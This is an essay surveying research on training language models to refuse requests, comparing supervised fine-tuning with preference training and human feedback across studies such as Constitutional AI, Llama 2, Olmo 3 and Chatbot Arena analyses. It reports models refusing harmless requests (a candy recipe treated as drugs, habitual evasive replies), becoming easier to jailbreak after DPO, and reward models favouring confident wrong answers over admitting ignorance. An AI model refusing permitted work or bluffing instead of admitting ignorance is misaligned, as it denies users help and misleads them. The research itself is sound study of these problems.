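Unlike the rewards above, which score all correct refusals equally, the reward in *Abstain-R1* is higher for refusals that explain what is missing. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3 points, and a clarification that identifies the missing information earns another 0.7. For example, if a problem asks for x² + y without defining y, a response that says "I don't know" and points out that y is undefined earns the full 1 point. If the response asks about an inessential detail instead, it earns only 0.3.

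DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference clarification for each question, and a small verifier model checked whether the trained model's clarification matched it. The reward therefore depended on the content of a refusal but required no human judgments. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1 point and an "I don't know" lost 1.

The researchers tested each training stage separately on a 3-billion-parameter model. The last column below gives the share of refusals that explained the problem correctly, calculated by dividing correct clarifications by refusals.

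| Training | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions with a correct clarification | Refusals with a correct clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% | 0.6% | 6% |
| SFT only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% | 37.0% | 71% |
| RL only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 53.3% | 8.5% | 13% |
| SFT, then RL | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 55.1% | 81% |
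| SFT, then RL without the clarification reward | 64.5% | 17.2% | 55.9% | 50.2% | 78% |
| SFT on many more examples | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% | 63.6% | 81% |

Reinforcement learning without SFT taught the model when to refuse but not what to say. It refused 65 percent of the unanswerable questions, yet only 13 percent of those refusals identified the problem. The untrained model almost never wrote a correct clarification, so there were few for the reward to reinforce.

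Adding reinforcement learning after SFT raised the share of unanswerable questions with a correct clarification from 37.0 to 55.1 percent. Most of that gain came from refusing more often, which would have added 11.5 points even if the quality of the clarifications had stayed at 71 percent. Better clarifications account for the other 6.6 points. The clarification reward contributed little to that improvement, since quality reached 78 percent without the reward and 81 percent with it. The models refused different sets of questions, which could also explain the three-point difference.

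The last row of the table matters most for comparing the methods. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 write example responses to the questions used in reinforcement learning, then continued SFT on those responses for the same number of steps. The resulting model, trained without any reward, explained its refusals correctly 81 percent of the time, the same as the model trained with reinforcement learning.

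SFT on more examples also made the model slightly better at deciding when to refuse. On an even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, the model would choose correctly between answering and refusing 77 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent after SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The researchers still prefer reinforcement learning for its overall balance, because it led to more correct answers on answerable questions (57.2 percent against 47.1) and fewer false refusals. That is a good reason to choose it for a general assistant, though most of its advantage is in answering questions rather than refusing them.

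The balance depends on the reward's penalty for needless refusals. When the researchers removed it, the model trained with reinforcement learning refused 36.2 percent of the answerable questions, compared with 24.1 percent after SFT on more examples. Its share of correct clarifications, 63.8 percent, was almost identical.

The verifier supplied the reward during training, and a stronger language model, o4-mini, judged the final results. Both checked clarifications against a reference, which is a narrower standard than usefulness. For example, a suggestion to look a bakery up on a map service would earn no credit, although many users would find it more helpful than "You haven't said which street the bakery is on", which might match the reference.

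### Decisions, wording and the shortage of human judges

Neither approach is consistently better at teaching a model when to refuse. SFT more reliably gets a model to refuse at all, as the experiments with news questions and images show. Preference training and reinforcement learning can then improve the balance between refusing too often and too rarely, if the data or the reward penalizes both errors. If it penalizes only one, the model drifts toward the other, and SFT may do better.

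Only the image study and *Abstain-R1* measured what the refusals contained. In both, SFT with enough suitable examples was at least as good as the alternatives at teaching models to give a reason for refusing. Neither measured whether the reasons helped anyone.

Of the nine studies discussed here, only the GopherCite study clearly trained its model on human comparisons, and only that study drew its main results from human judges. The judges rated the model's answers but not its refusals. The other results therefore concern learning from pairs or rewards in general, and it remains open whether human feedback makes a model more helpful when it has to admit that it lacks the answer.

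## Does preference training beat supervised fine-tuning when a policy forbids the answer?

Adding preference training to SFT usually makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests, but it can make the model comply with more harmful ones. There is less evidence on how replies are worded, and it conflicts. Human judges preferred an Anthropic model's replies after reinforcement learning, but an automatic judge scored a smaller model's replies in Hausa, a West African language, much lower after DPO.

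### Constitutional AI

An assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF often answered sensitive questions with canned replies such as "I can't answer that," because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a model that would refuse harmful requests and explain why.

For the supervised stage, the researchers gave harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful. When asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to criticize and rewrite its reply. In the new version, it advised against the hacking as an invasion of privacy that could lead to legal trouble. The researchers collected such revisions for 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them, along with ordinary helpful answers.

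In the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. Another language model chose the better one according to a written principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then applied reinforcement learning. AI therefore supplied all the preferences about harmlessness.

Crowdworkers then chatted with two models at a time and picked the better reply at each turn. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, covering 24 versions of the models. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which only the differences between scores matter. On harmlessness, the four main kinds of model came out in this order:

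| Rank | Model | SFT on revised replies | Who compared replies for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Yes | A language model |
| 2 | RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness | No | Crowdworkers |
| 3 | SFT alone | Yes | Nobody |
| 4 | RLHF for helpfulness only | No | Nobody |

The wording of a refusal affected this ranking only as a tie-breaker, because the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the reply that explained the problem over the evasive one when both were equally harmless. The scores don't show how much of the first model's lead over SFT came from giving less harmful help and how much from better explanations. Bai and colleagues report that this model was almost never evasive, but the revised replies used for SFT were rarely evasive either, so the model may have learned this from those examples. Reinforcement learning also used about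 965,000 prompts that the supervised stage did not, and the extra data could account for part of the lead.

The second-placed model provides the study's closest test of human feedback. It beat the SFT model even though the tie-breaking instruction disfavored its evasive style. But it had no supervised stage, so the result doesn't show what human feedback adds to SFT. Its harmlessness score also fell late in training, and the researchers suspect it was becoming more evasive.

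Too much training on AI feedback made the model harsh with users who made harmful requests, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. The researchers reduced these problems by rewriting some of the principles and training the reward model on less extreme preferences.

### Why Meta stopped writing refusals

Llama 2's safety training did use human comparisons. Touvron and colleagues collected only a few thousand written safety examples before switching entirely to RLHF. By then the model's safe replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's. They also found that annotators' writing varied a great deal, and a model trained on it imitates the poor examples along with the good ones. They thought annotators would be more consistent when comparing two replies, and could recognize a good reply they couldn't have written.

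These reasons are sensible, but the published results don't test them. The report compares responses from before and after safety RLHF for one request, a scam email asking for $10,000. An early SFT version wrote the email. The final RLHF version refused, explained that such emails are unethical and possibly illegal, and suggested legitimate ways to communicate online. The RLHF version made a better decision, but the SFT version didn't refuse, so there is no SFT refusal to compare with the RLHF one.

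In a larger test, adding safety prompts to the RLHF stage raised replies' safety scores without noticeably lowering their helpfulness scores. The scores came from Meta's reward models, the same kind that had guided the training. Human raters also judged the finished models on about 2,000 prompts, using a five-point scale that gave a safe but unhelpful reply a 3 and a safe, very helpful one a 5. Meta used these ratings to compare Llama 2 with other companies' models. The raters did not score the SFT version, which could have shown whether RLHF improved refusals.

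The researchers measured the effect of more safety data by keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and increasing the safety examples from none to about 100,000. The false refusal rate rose from 15 to 27 percent on 210 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, but stayed at or below 0.05 percent on ordinary prompts.

One of the false refusals responded to a request for a recipe for Christmas crack, a candy. The model warned that crack cocaine is dangerous and illegal, and suggested addiction treatment centers and hotlines. This refusal would score 2 on Robinson and Rivera's scale from 0 to 2 because it gives a reason and a way forward, but it doesn't help someone who wants to make candy.

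More safety data may also have made some refusals less useful. When asked for jokes for a comedy roast, the model trained on a quarter of the safety data declined to be offensive but offered two mild jokes. The models trained on half or all of the data gave only general advice about being witty. The safety score hardly changed, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.48 with a quarter of the data to 0.38 with all of it. The researchers picked this single prompt as an illustration, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

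### Olmo 3 after each stage of training

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports scores for each stage of training of the Allen Institute for AI's open models, which few developers do. The models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models write out their reasoning first. For part of the Instruct models' DPO data, GPT-4.1 judged four replies to each prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

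Both SFT and DPO used refusal data from CoCoNot, a public dataset that Brahman and colleagues released in 2024 to teach models when not to comply. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 10,957 CoCoNot examples among about 2.1 million for SFT, and 2,203 CoCoNot pairs among about 150,000 for DPO. Because both stages used the dataset, and it made up so little of either, we can't tell from Olmo's scores whether CoCoNot works better as SFT examples or as DPO pairs. The developers also tried DPO without any safety prompts, but for that experiment they list results only for general abilities such as mathematics and following instructions.

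The table below gives results from two safety tests. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, all written in the style of a jailbreak (an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules). HarmBench contains harmful requests that are stated directly. An automatic classifier labeled the replies.

| Model and stage | Disguised harmful requests refused | Disguised harmless requests refused | Safe replies on HarmBench |
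|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B, SFT | 80.9% | 11.9% | 87.7% |
| Instruct 7B, DPO | 72.5% | 3.6% | 94.3% |
| Instruct 7B, final | 69.1% | 2.0% | 94.9% |
| Instruct 32B, SFT | 83.5% | 13.1% | 90.5% |
| Instruct 32B, DPO | 51.5% | 0.4% | 93.9% |
| Instruct 32B, final | 60.5% | 1.2% | 96.0% |
| Think 7B, SFT | 23.4% | 0.9% | 67.8% |
| Think 7B, DPO | 27.5% | 1.5% | 72.7% |
| Think 7B, final | 39.0% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
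| Think 32B, SFT | 17.6% | 0.8% | 66.5% |
| Think 32B, DPO | 17.5% | 0.4% | 69.7% |
| Think 32B, final (3.0) | 25.6% | 0.3% | 73.5% |

On disguised requests, DPO nearly eliminated the Instruct models' false refusals, but it also made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The 32B model wrongly refused about 32 fewer of the 250 harmless requests, and it stopped refusing about 640 of the 2,000 harmful ones. With harmful and harmless requests weighted equally, its decision accuracy fell from 85 to 76 percent, while the 7B model's stayed at about 84.5 percent. So DPO made both models more willing to answer but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

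The HarmBench results are more favorable to DPO, which made replies safer in all four models. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, accuracy changed by about two points at most. DPO evidently weakened the models' refusals mainly on requests written to get around them, rather than in general.

An outside audit is less reassuring about ordinary harmful requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran the 7B models on two other sets of harmful prompts, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. These are the shares of final answers it labeled unsafe:

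| Model | SORRY-Bench (440 prompts) | AILuminate (1,200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced nearly all of the improvement over the base model. DPO then raised the share of unsafe answers in both branches, and reinforcement learning reversed some of that increase on SORRY-Bench. From SFT to the final Instruct model, unsafe answers rose by about four on SORRY-Bench, which could be chance, and by about 60 on AILuminate, which is too many to dismiss. The audit used no harmless prompts, so it didn't measure whether the model also became more useful. Its results also conflict with the HarmBench results for the same models, perhaps because the prompts and judges were different.

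### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

In the Olmo experiments, safety was a small part of a general training program. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, used data made specifically to teach models which requests to refuse. They made templates by removing the harmful words from requests, translated the templates, and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms. A question about making an illegal drug at home could become one about making soap. The two versions look alike, so a model has to tell them apart by what the user is asking for.

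The researchers first used SFT on refusals and helpful answers that another language model, Gemma 4, had written. They then applied DPO to pairs of replies sampled from the fine-tuned model. A third model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, judged the results. The table shows each rate after SFT and after DPO. The first two columns of results come from tests in up to 60 languages. OR-Bench is a separate, existing test of false refusals.

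| Starting model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless twins refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, base | 3.3% → 1.5% | 13.5% → 7.7% | 15.0% → 23.7% |
| Apertus 8B, instruct | 3.0% → 1.4% | 13.4% → 6.3% | 27.4% → 34.6% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, instruct | 3.0% → 1.3% | 13.5% → 6.0% | 45.6% → 38.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruct | 4.3% → 2.9% | 28.4% → 19.8% | 26.4% → 49.8% |
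| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 1.7% → 2.0% | 14.1% → 5.3% | 35.7% → 24.8% |

On the twins, DPO reduced false refusals in all five cases. It also reduced unsafe answers in four cases and barely changed them in the fifth. This is an improvement in telling the two kinds of request apart, which Olmo's own DPO stage didn't achieve on disguised requests.

The improvement may not extend much beyond this kind of prompt. On OR-Bench, refusals increased in three of the five cases and nearly doubled for Olmo. The test twins came from new requests but were built the same way as the training data, so DPO may have partly taught the models to recognize the templates.

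Both tests also count some justified refusals as false. The researchers' judge model classified about 20 percent of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful. Safety experts who spoke the languages checked a sample of the twins and agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels.

### Better decisions and worse replies in Hausa

Neither set of experiments measured the quality of the refusals. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, measured both quality and decisions, before and after DPO. They took 10,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, from the English dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and machine-translated them into Hausa. People corrected 3,000 of the translations. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on the preferred responses, followed by DPO on the pairs, once with the corrected data alone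 and once with all 10,000 examples.

The researchers tested each version on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Google's Gemini did all the rating, and the researchers report no check of its ratings against Hausa speakers' ratings. It rated each reply's quality as high (1 point), medium (0.5) or low (0). To rate high, a refusal had to be polite and give a reason in natural Hausa, so the score combines how informative a reply is with how well it uses the language.

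| Version | False refusals | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Quality of replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.6% | 25.6% | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected data | 40.5% | 18.0% | 0.238 |
| SFT and DPO, corrected data | 11.0% | 25.5% | 0.023 |
| SFT, all data | 24.5% | 26.0% | 0.350 |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 11.0% | 23.5% | 0.036 |

With the corrected data, DPO cut false refusals from 81 prompts (40.5 percent) to 22 (11.0 percent). But Gemini then rated 94 to 95 percent of the replies to harmful prompts as low in quality. SFT had done better, but Gemini still rated 68 percent of such replies low after training on the corrected data and 55 percent after training on all the data. The researchers conclude that a model learns how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO.

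The replies don't support that conclusion well. All five versions have a "refusal rate" of 100 percent on harmful prompts, even the one with no extra training, because Gemini counted any reply without harmful content as safe. Many of these replies were not refusals. When a prompt asked how to steal candles from a particular store, the version with no extra training rambled about the store, and the version with DPO on the corrected data made up facts about the brand's history. The low scores therefore partly measure incoherent text and are weak evidence of whether DPO makes a real refusal less informative.

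Oddly, the DPO versions also score almost the same as the untrained model on every measure. When asked about a Hausa food called *dahu*, they replied in Chinese, as the untrained model had, while the SFT versions replied in Hausa. DPO normally measures changes against the SFT model, so the result should stay fairly close to that model, but here it seems to have lost nearly everything SFT taught. A technical fault could produce this pattern. The researchers used LoRA, which stores what a model learns in a small set of additional weights. If the model ran without the weights from SFT, it would behave much like the untrained model. Nothing in the paper confirms or rules out this explanation.

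The researchers attribute the drop to DPO's objective instead. They argue that it rewards a response only for being more likely than the rejected one, so it doesn't train the model to write fluent Hausa. This describes the formula fairly, but they didn't test whether it caused the drop, and DPO has the same objective in English, where models usually stay fluent. A straightforward test would be to add an SFT term to the DPO loss, as Razin's team did to keep a model from losing its refusals. If the quality recovered, the explanation would be much more convincing.

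A separate problem is that the false-refusal figures contradict the helpfulness scores. Gemini labeled each reply to a harmless prompt as helpful, partial or refused, and the helpfulness score is the share of helpful replies plus half the share of partial ones. If only 11 percent of the replies were refusals, the other 89 percent were helpful or partial, so the score must be at least 44.5 percent. The reported score is 25.5 percent, which is possible only if Gemini labeled at least 49 percent of the replies as refusals. The figures for the other four versions contradict each other in the same way.

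| Version | Reported false refusals | Lowest share of "refused" labels that fits the helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.6% | 49% |
| SFT, corrected data | 40.5% | 64% |
| SFT and DPO, corrected data | 11.0% | 49% |
| SFT, all data | 24.5% | 48% |
| SFT and DPO, all data | 11.0% | 53% |

The "refused" label also covered unhelpful non-answers, but the researchers may have left those out when they counted false refusals. If so, some of the improvement consists of refusals that turned into useless answers. One harmless prompt asked for the name of the king of Kano, a city in Nigeria. After SFT on the corrected data, the model refused. After DPO, it gave a muddled reply that didn't include the name, but Gemini rated the reply partial, so it no longer counted as a false refusal.

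### Language, size or data?

The studies agree most on false refusals, probably because of how the models behaved after SFT. Wherever DPO cut false refusals sharply, the SFT model had been refusing more than a tenth of the harmless prompts. Olmo's Think models refused less than 1 percent of them after SFT, so DPO had almost nothing to correct. DPO is unlikely to help as much when the SFT model already answers nearly every harmless request.

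The training data seem to explain much of the disagreement about harmful requests. Olmo's developers used preference pairs on many subjects, and their Instruct models became easier to trick. Neuwinger and colleagues started from the finished 7B Instruct model and used pairs made for safety training. Their DPO stage reduced both unsafe answers and false refusals, at least on prompts similar to the training data. Model size is a less likely explanation. Refusals of disguised harmful requests fell by 8 points in Olmo's 7B Instruct model and by 32 points in the 32B one, so larger models don't seem to be less affected.

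Language could explain why the Hausa and Anthropic studies disagree about quality. Qwen could barely write Hausa before SFT, so if it lost what SFT had taught it, it would also lose the ability to write a coherent refusal. An English model would still write fluently because it learned English in pretraining. But the studies also differ in other ways. Anthropic's model was about seven times as large, its reinforcement learning kept scoring new replies during training, and people judged the results.

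Repeating the Hausa experiment in English would help separate these explanations. The original dataset is in English, so the researchers could use the same pairs, model and judge. If DPO again returned the quality scores to their pre-SFT level, the language would not be the cause.

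## What do annotators and users reward in a refusal?

RLHF can improve refusals only in ways that its judges reward. A user may reward a refusal because they like it, and an annotator may do so because it follows a developer's instructions, but neither reason guarantees that the refusal helps the person who receives it. On the bakery question, the user would probably prefer the invented answer "It opens at 7 a.m." at first. An annotator instructed to check facts would rank that answer last, and so would the user after arriving to find the bakery closed.

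### Five ways to turn down a request

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to different refusals. They used GPT-4o to write neutral-sounding questions, then gave each one a benign and a malicious motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or want to rework the jokes to offend certain groups. The researchers kept a question only if at least five of six annotators read its motives as intended.

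Next, 480 people in the United States each used four chatbots, which covered offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two questions, one with each motive, for a total of 3,840 evaluations. They rated every reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration, and said each time whether they would use the chatbot again.

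The replies, which GPT-4o had written in advance, followed five strategies:

| Strategy | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines and says nothing more |
| Explanation | Declines and gives the reason |
| Redirection | Declines, then offers related information |
| Partial compliance | Gives vague, general information without saying that it is declining |
| Full compliance | Answers the question completely |

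Every participant saw each of the four kinds of refusal once and full compliance four times. That gives 480 ratings for each kind of refusal and 1,920 for full compliance.

People liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with a malicious motive, and liked direct refusals least. Partial compliance lowered every positive measure, including helpfulness and satisfaction, by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirections rated between these two, with explanations slightly ahead, mainly because people found them more transparent.

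Direct refusals and explanations both withhold everything the user asked for, so comparing them best isolates the effect of wording. The comparison suggests that people prefer a refusal with an explanation to a direct one. Partial compliance is harder to interpret because it also gives the user some information. But redirection gives information too, and people liked it no better than an explanation. People may like partial compliance partly because it avoids the word "can't."

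Rewarding partial compliance could be risky because it can hide what the model doesn't know. On the bakery question, a partially compliant reply might be, "Many bakeries open early in the morning, though hours can vary." This is friendly and true, but the user may not realize that anything is missing, whereas "I don't know where you live" would give them a reason to look elsewhere. Zheng's team measured how people reacted to the replies, but not whether they later found what they needed.

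The participants were also playing a role, so someone who only pretended to want jokes lost nothing when the chatbot refused. The researchers couldn't check how faithfully participants played their roles. Each exchange ended after one reply, so participants couldn't rephrase the question or ask why the chatbot had refused.

People's motives had almost no effect on their ratings overall. The ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what people had expected. This finding is limited because people reported their expectations after reading the reply, and some may have decided that they had expected whatever they liked. People with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to refusals than people with a benign one, so a developer shouldn't use such ratings to decide which requests to refuse.

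Zheng and colleagues also had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same strategies. The reward models often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four kinds of refusal, and several ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. Reinforcement learning with these reward models would therefore tend to move a model away from the refusals that participants liked best.

The disagreement is clearest when the user's motive is malicious, and in those cases a developer may have good reason to overrule the user. When the motive is benign, the researchers describe the scores inconsistently. They write that partial compliance was often the least favored refusal in all conditions, but also that reward models favored full and partial compliance when a neutral-sounding question had a benign motive.

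### Votes on Chatbot Arena

People on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two language models, ask their own questions and so have more reason to care about the answers. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single question. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest and was 88 percent accurate on a test set. Pasch's "ethical" and "technical" refusals correspond roughly to should-not refusals and cannot-refusals.

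| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Cannot-refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Should-not refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Voters disliked both technical and ethical refusals, but they disliked the ethical ones much more. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the system, whereas an ethical refusal can sound like a judgment of the person asking. The votes can't confirm this because voters didn't give their reasons.

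Many voters may have been objecting to the decision to refuse rather than the wording. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in 70 percent of the prompts that drew a should-not refusal. Some of these prompts asked for lighthearted jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for flagged ones. When the tool flagged a request as illicit, refusals still lost more than twice as often as they won (34 percent to 15 percent), and the other 51 percent were ties. Both models probably refused in many of the ties.

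Pasch found some evidence that wording matters. Among should-not refusals, which had an average win rate of 8 percent, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a win rate 9 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval roughly 3 to 15 points). Pasch takes this as a sign that people appreciate explanations and alternatives. But the same increase in length went with a gain of 7.9 points across all replies, so voters may just like longer text. Length had no clear effect for cannot-refusals.

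Refusals closer in meaning to the prompt also did better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation of similarity for should-not refusals and 2.5 for cannot refusals. This is a small but more relevant sign that people prefer a refusal that addresses their question.

A model trained on votes like these will mostly learn whether to refuse. Only votes between two refusals directly measure which wording people prefer, and Pasch doesn't report those votes separately.

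### How instructions can reward evasion

Anthropic's early preference data had the opposite bias. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers did two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more *harmful* reply, which continued the conversation. The preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) learned to score the less harmful reply higher.

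A worker who asks for help planning a bank robbery might get two refusals, one bare and one that explains the problem and tries to talk the worker out of it. Neither is harmful, so the worker has no good reason to choose between them. The researchers also left out comparisons with only the weakest level of preference, which probably removed many pairs like this one. Bai and colleagues point out that the model learned from the data what not to do, but beyond the first turn of a conversation it never saw what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. The model could probably get a very good score just by replying "I can't answer that."

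Many of the early models Bai and colleagues trained with human feedback gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their later work on Constitutional AI adds that after one objectionable request, the assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers rewarded this evasion in their choices but didn't necessarily like it, since they were asked to look for harm. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they planned to have workers pick the best reply in future.

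The same project shows how feedback can discourage cannot-refusals. The researchers tested their preference model on pairs of replies with a known better choice. In the three cases where it was most confidently wrong, it had preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. One question asked how American presidential elections work. The better reply was "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer. Perhaps you can Google it?" The worse one gave a detailed explanation with several errors, including the claim that there are 270 electors in total. (There are 538.)

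This is an extreme example, because researchers wrote both replies by hand and the preference model had trained only on text from language models. The refusal isn't very useful either, since most people would expect a chatbot to know the answer. But the crowdworkers' habits support the same conclusion. They often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and the researchers didn't expect them to check many facts.

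### Different datasets, different preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned each reply in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a small neural network to describe each difference with about four features out of a possible 32, and a language model put each feature into words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

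These are the features most relevant to refusals in three of the datasets. HH-RLHF is the public version of Anthropic's data, and PRISM contains conversations in which researchers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 points |
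| Chatbot Arena | Claims it can generate images instead of saying it can't | −3 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |

Arena voters mark down refusals, while Anthropic's crowdworkers mark down replies that help with violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix several datasets, so they may train a model both to answer and to refuse the same kind of request. People in PRISM preferred a neutral discussion of the subject, and disliked both replies that took a firm side and replies that refused to take any position.

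Only the image generation row covers a plain inability, and refusals of that kind hardly affected the vote. This fits Pasch's finding that people resent a technical limit less than an ethical one.

The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF is more worrying for cannot-refusals. Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as those on mathematics and coding. Many of the remaining questions ask for advice, where "I'm not sure" may be a poor reply, but a reward model could learn to penalize uncertainty everywhere, including on questions that the language model can't answer. The estimates are correlations, though, so annotators may have disliked some other quality of uncertain replies.

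### What training on these votes does

Movva's team trained a reward model on Arena's votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores the best reply highest. The model was right on only 8.9 percent of the safety questions, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers then took up to 1,000 comparisons in which an unsafe reply had beaten a refusal, and swapped the winner and the loser. With all 1,000 swapped, accuracy on safety rose to 46.2 percent with no measurable loss on the rest of the test, so the votes against refusals had caused much of the problem.

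Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, trained a language model directly on Arena's votes. They were mainly interested in whether the last text a model reads in pretraining affects how it responds to later training. They fine-tuned small models of about 1 billion parameters on 100,000 examples, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests, then ran DPO on about 20,000 comparisons from the Arena. These are the results for the model whose pretraining had ended with ordinary web text:

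| Test of harmful requests | Refusals lost during DPO |
|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.6 points |
| BeaverTails | 10.2 points |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 15.5 points |
| Average | 9.1 points |

The average refusal rate was 89.5 percent before DPO, so DPO removed about a tenth of the refusals that SFT had taught. The rate fell less, by 6.8 points, in a matching model whose pretraining had ended with safety text. Three runs of each version gave very similar results.

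Other experiments in the same paper suggest that the voters' dislike of refusals explains at most part of the loss. When Lu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset scored by AI, the web-text model lost 32.2 points. That run used three times as many comparisons as the run on the voters' preferences, and the loss per training step was about the same in both. The model also lost 16.9 points after reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to refusals, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, where a program checked the answers. Small models may partly forget how to refuse whenever later training doesn't reward it.

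A researcher could isolate the effect of the votes by repeating the Arena experiment twice, once without the comparisons that involve refusals and once with the winners of those comparisons swapped as Movva's team did. If refusals fell as much in both new runs as in the original, the voters' opinion of refusals would not be the cause.

The study counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so it can't show whether the remaining refusals became more informative. It also doesn't report whether the Arena votes reduced false refusals.

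### How consistent people are

All this assumes that labels reflect fairly stable opinions. In the Anthropic study, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of roughly 320 comparisons. Two people picking at random between two replies would agree about half the time, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.26. That is close to the agreement between the two students who rated crisis refusals for Barmina and colleagues.

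Individual raters are also inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked in PRISM for people who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale that goes up to 100. In 44 of those 136, the prompt and reply were identical. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

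In an example closer to refusals, one person rated a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. The same could happen with almost any polite refusal.

Purely random errors weaken what a reward model learns without reversing it. In the earlier bakery example, the informative refusal scored 1.5 points higher than the hard refusal, which means that annotators preferred it 82 percent of the time. Suppose half the votes are now coin flips. The informative refusal wins

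0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.66

of the comparisons, and the gap in scores shrinks to ln(0.66 / 0.34), or about 0.66 points. After RLHF with β = 1, the model had given about 75 informative refusals for every 100 hard ones. With the noisy votes it would give only about 32. Collecting more votes of the same quality would make the estimate of the gap more precise but wouldn't widen it. A developer could compensate by lowering β, though this would also strengthen any other habit that the reward model had picked up.

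Errors are more serious when they lean in one direction. Ghafouri's team also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One person rated a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100, then rated a differently worded request for essentially the same thing 0. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

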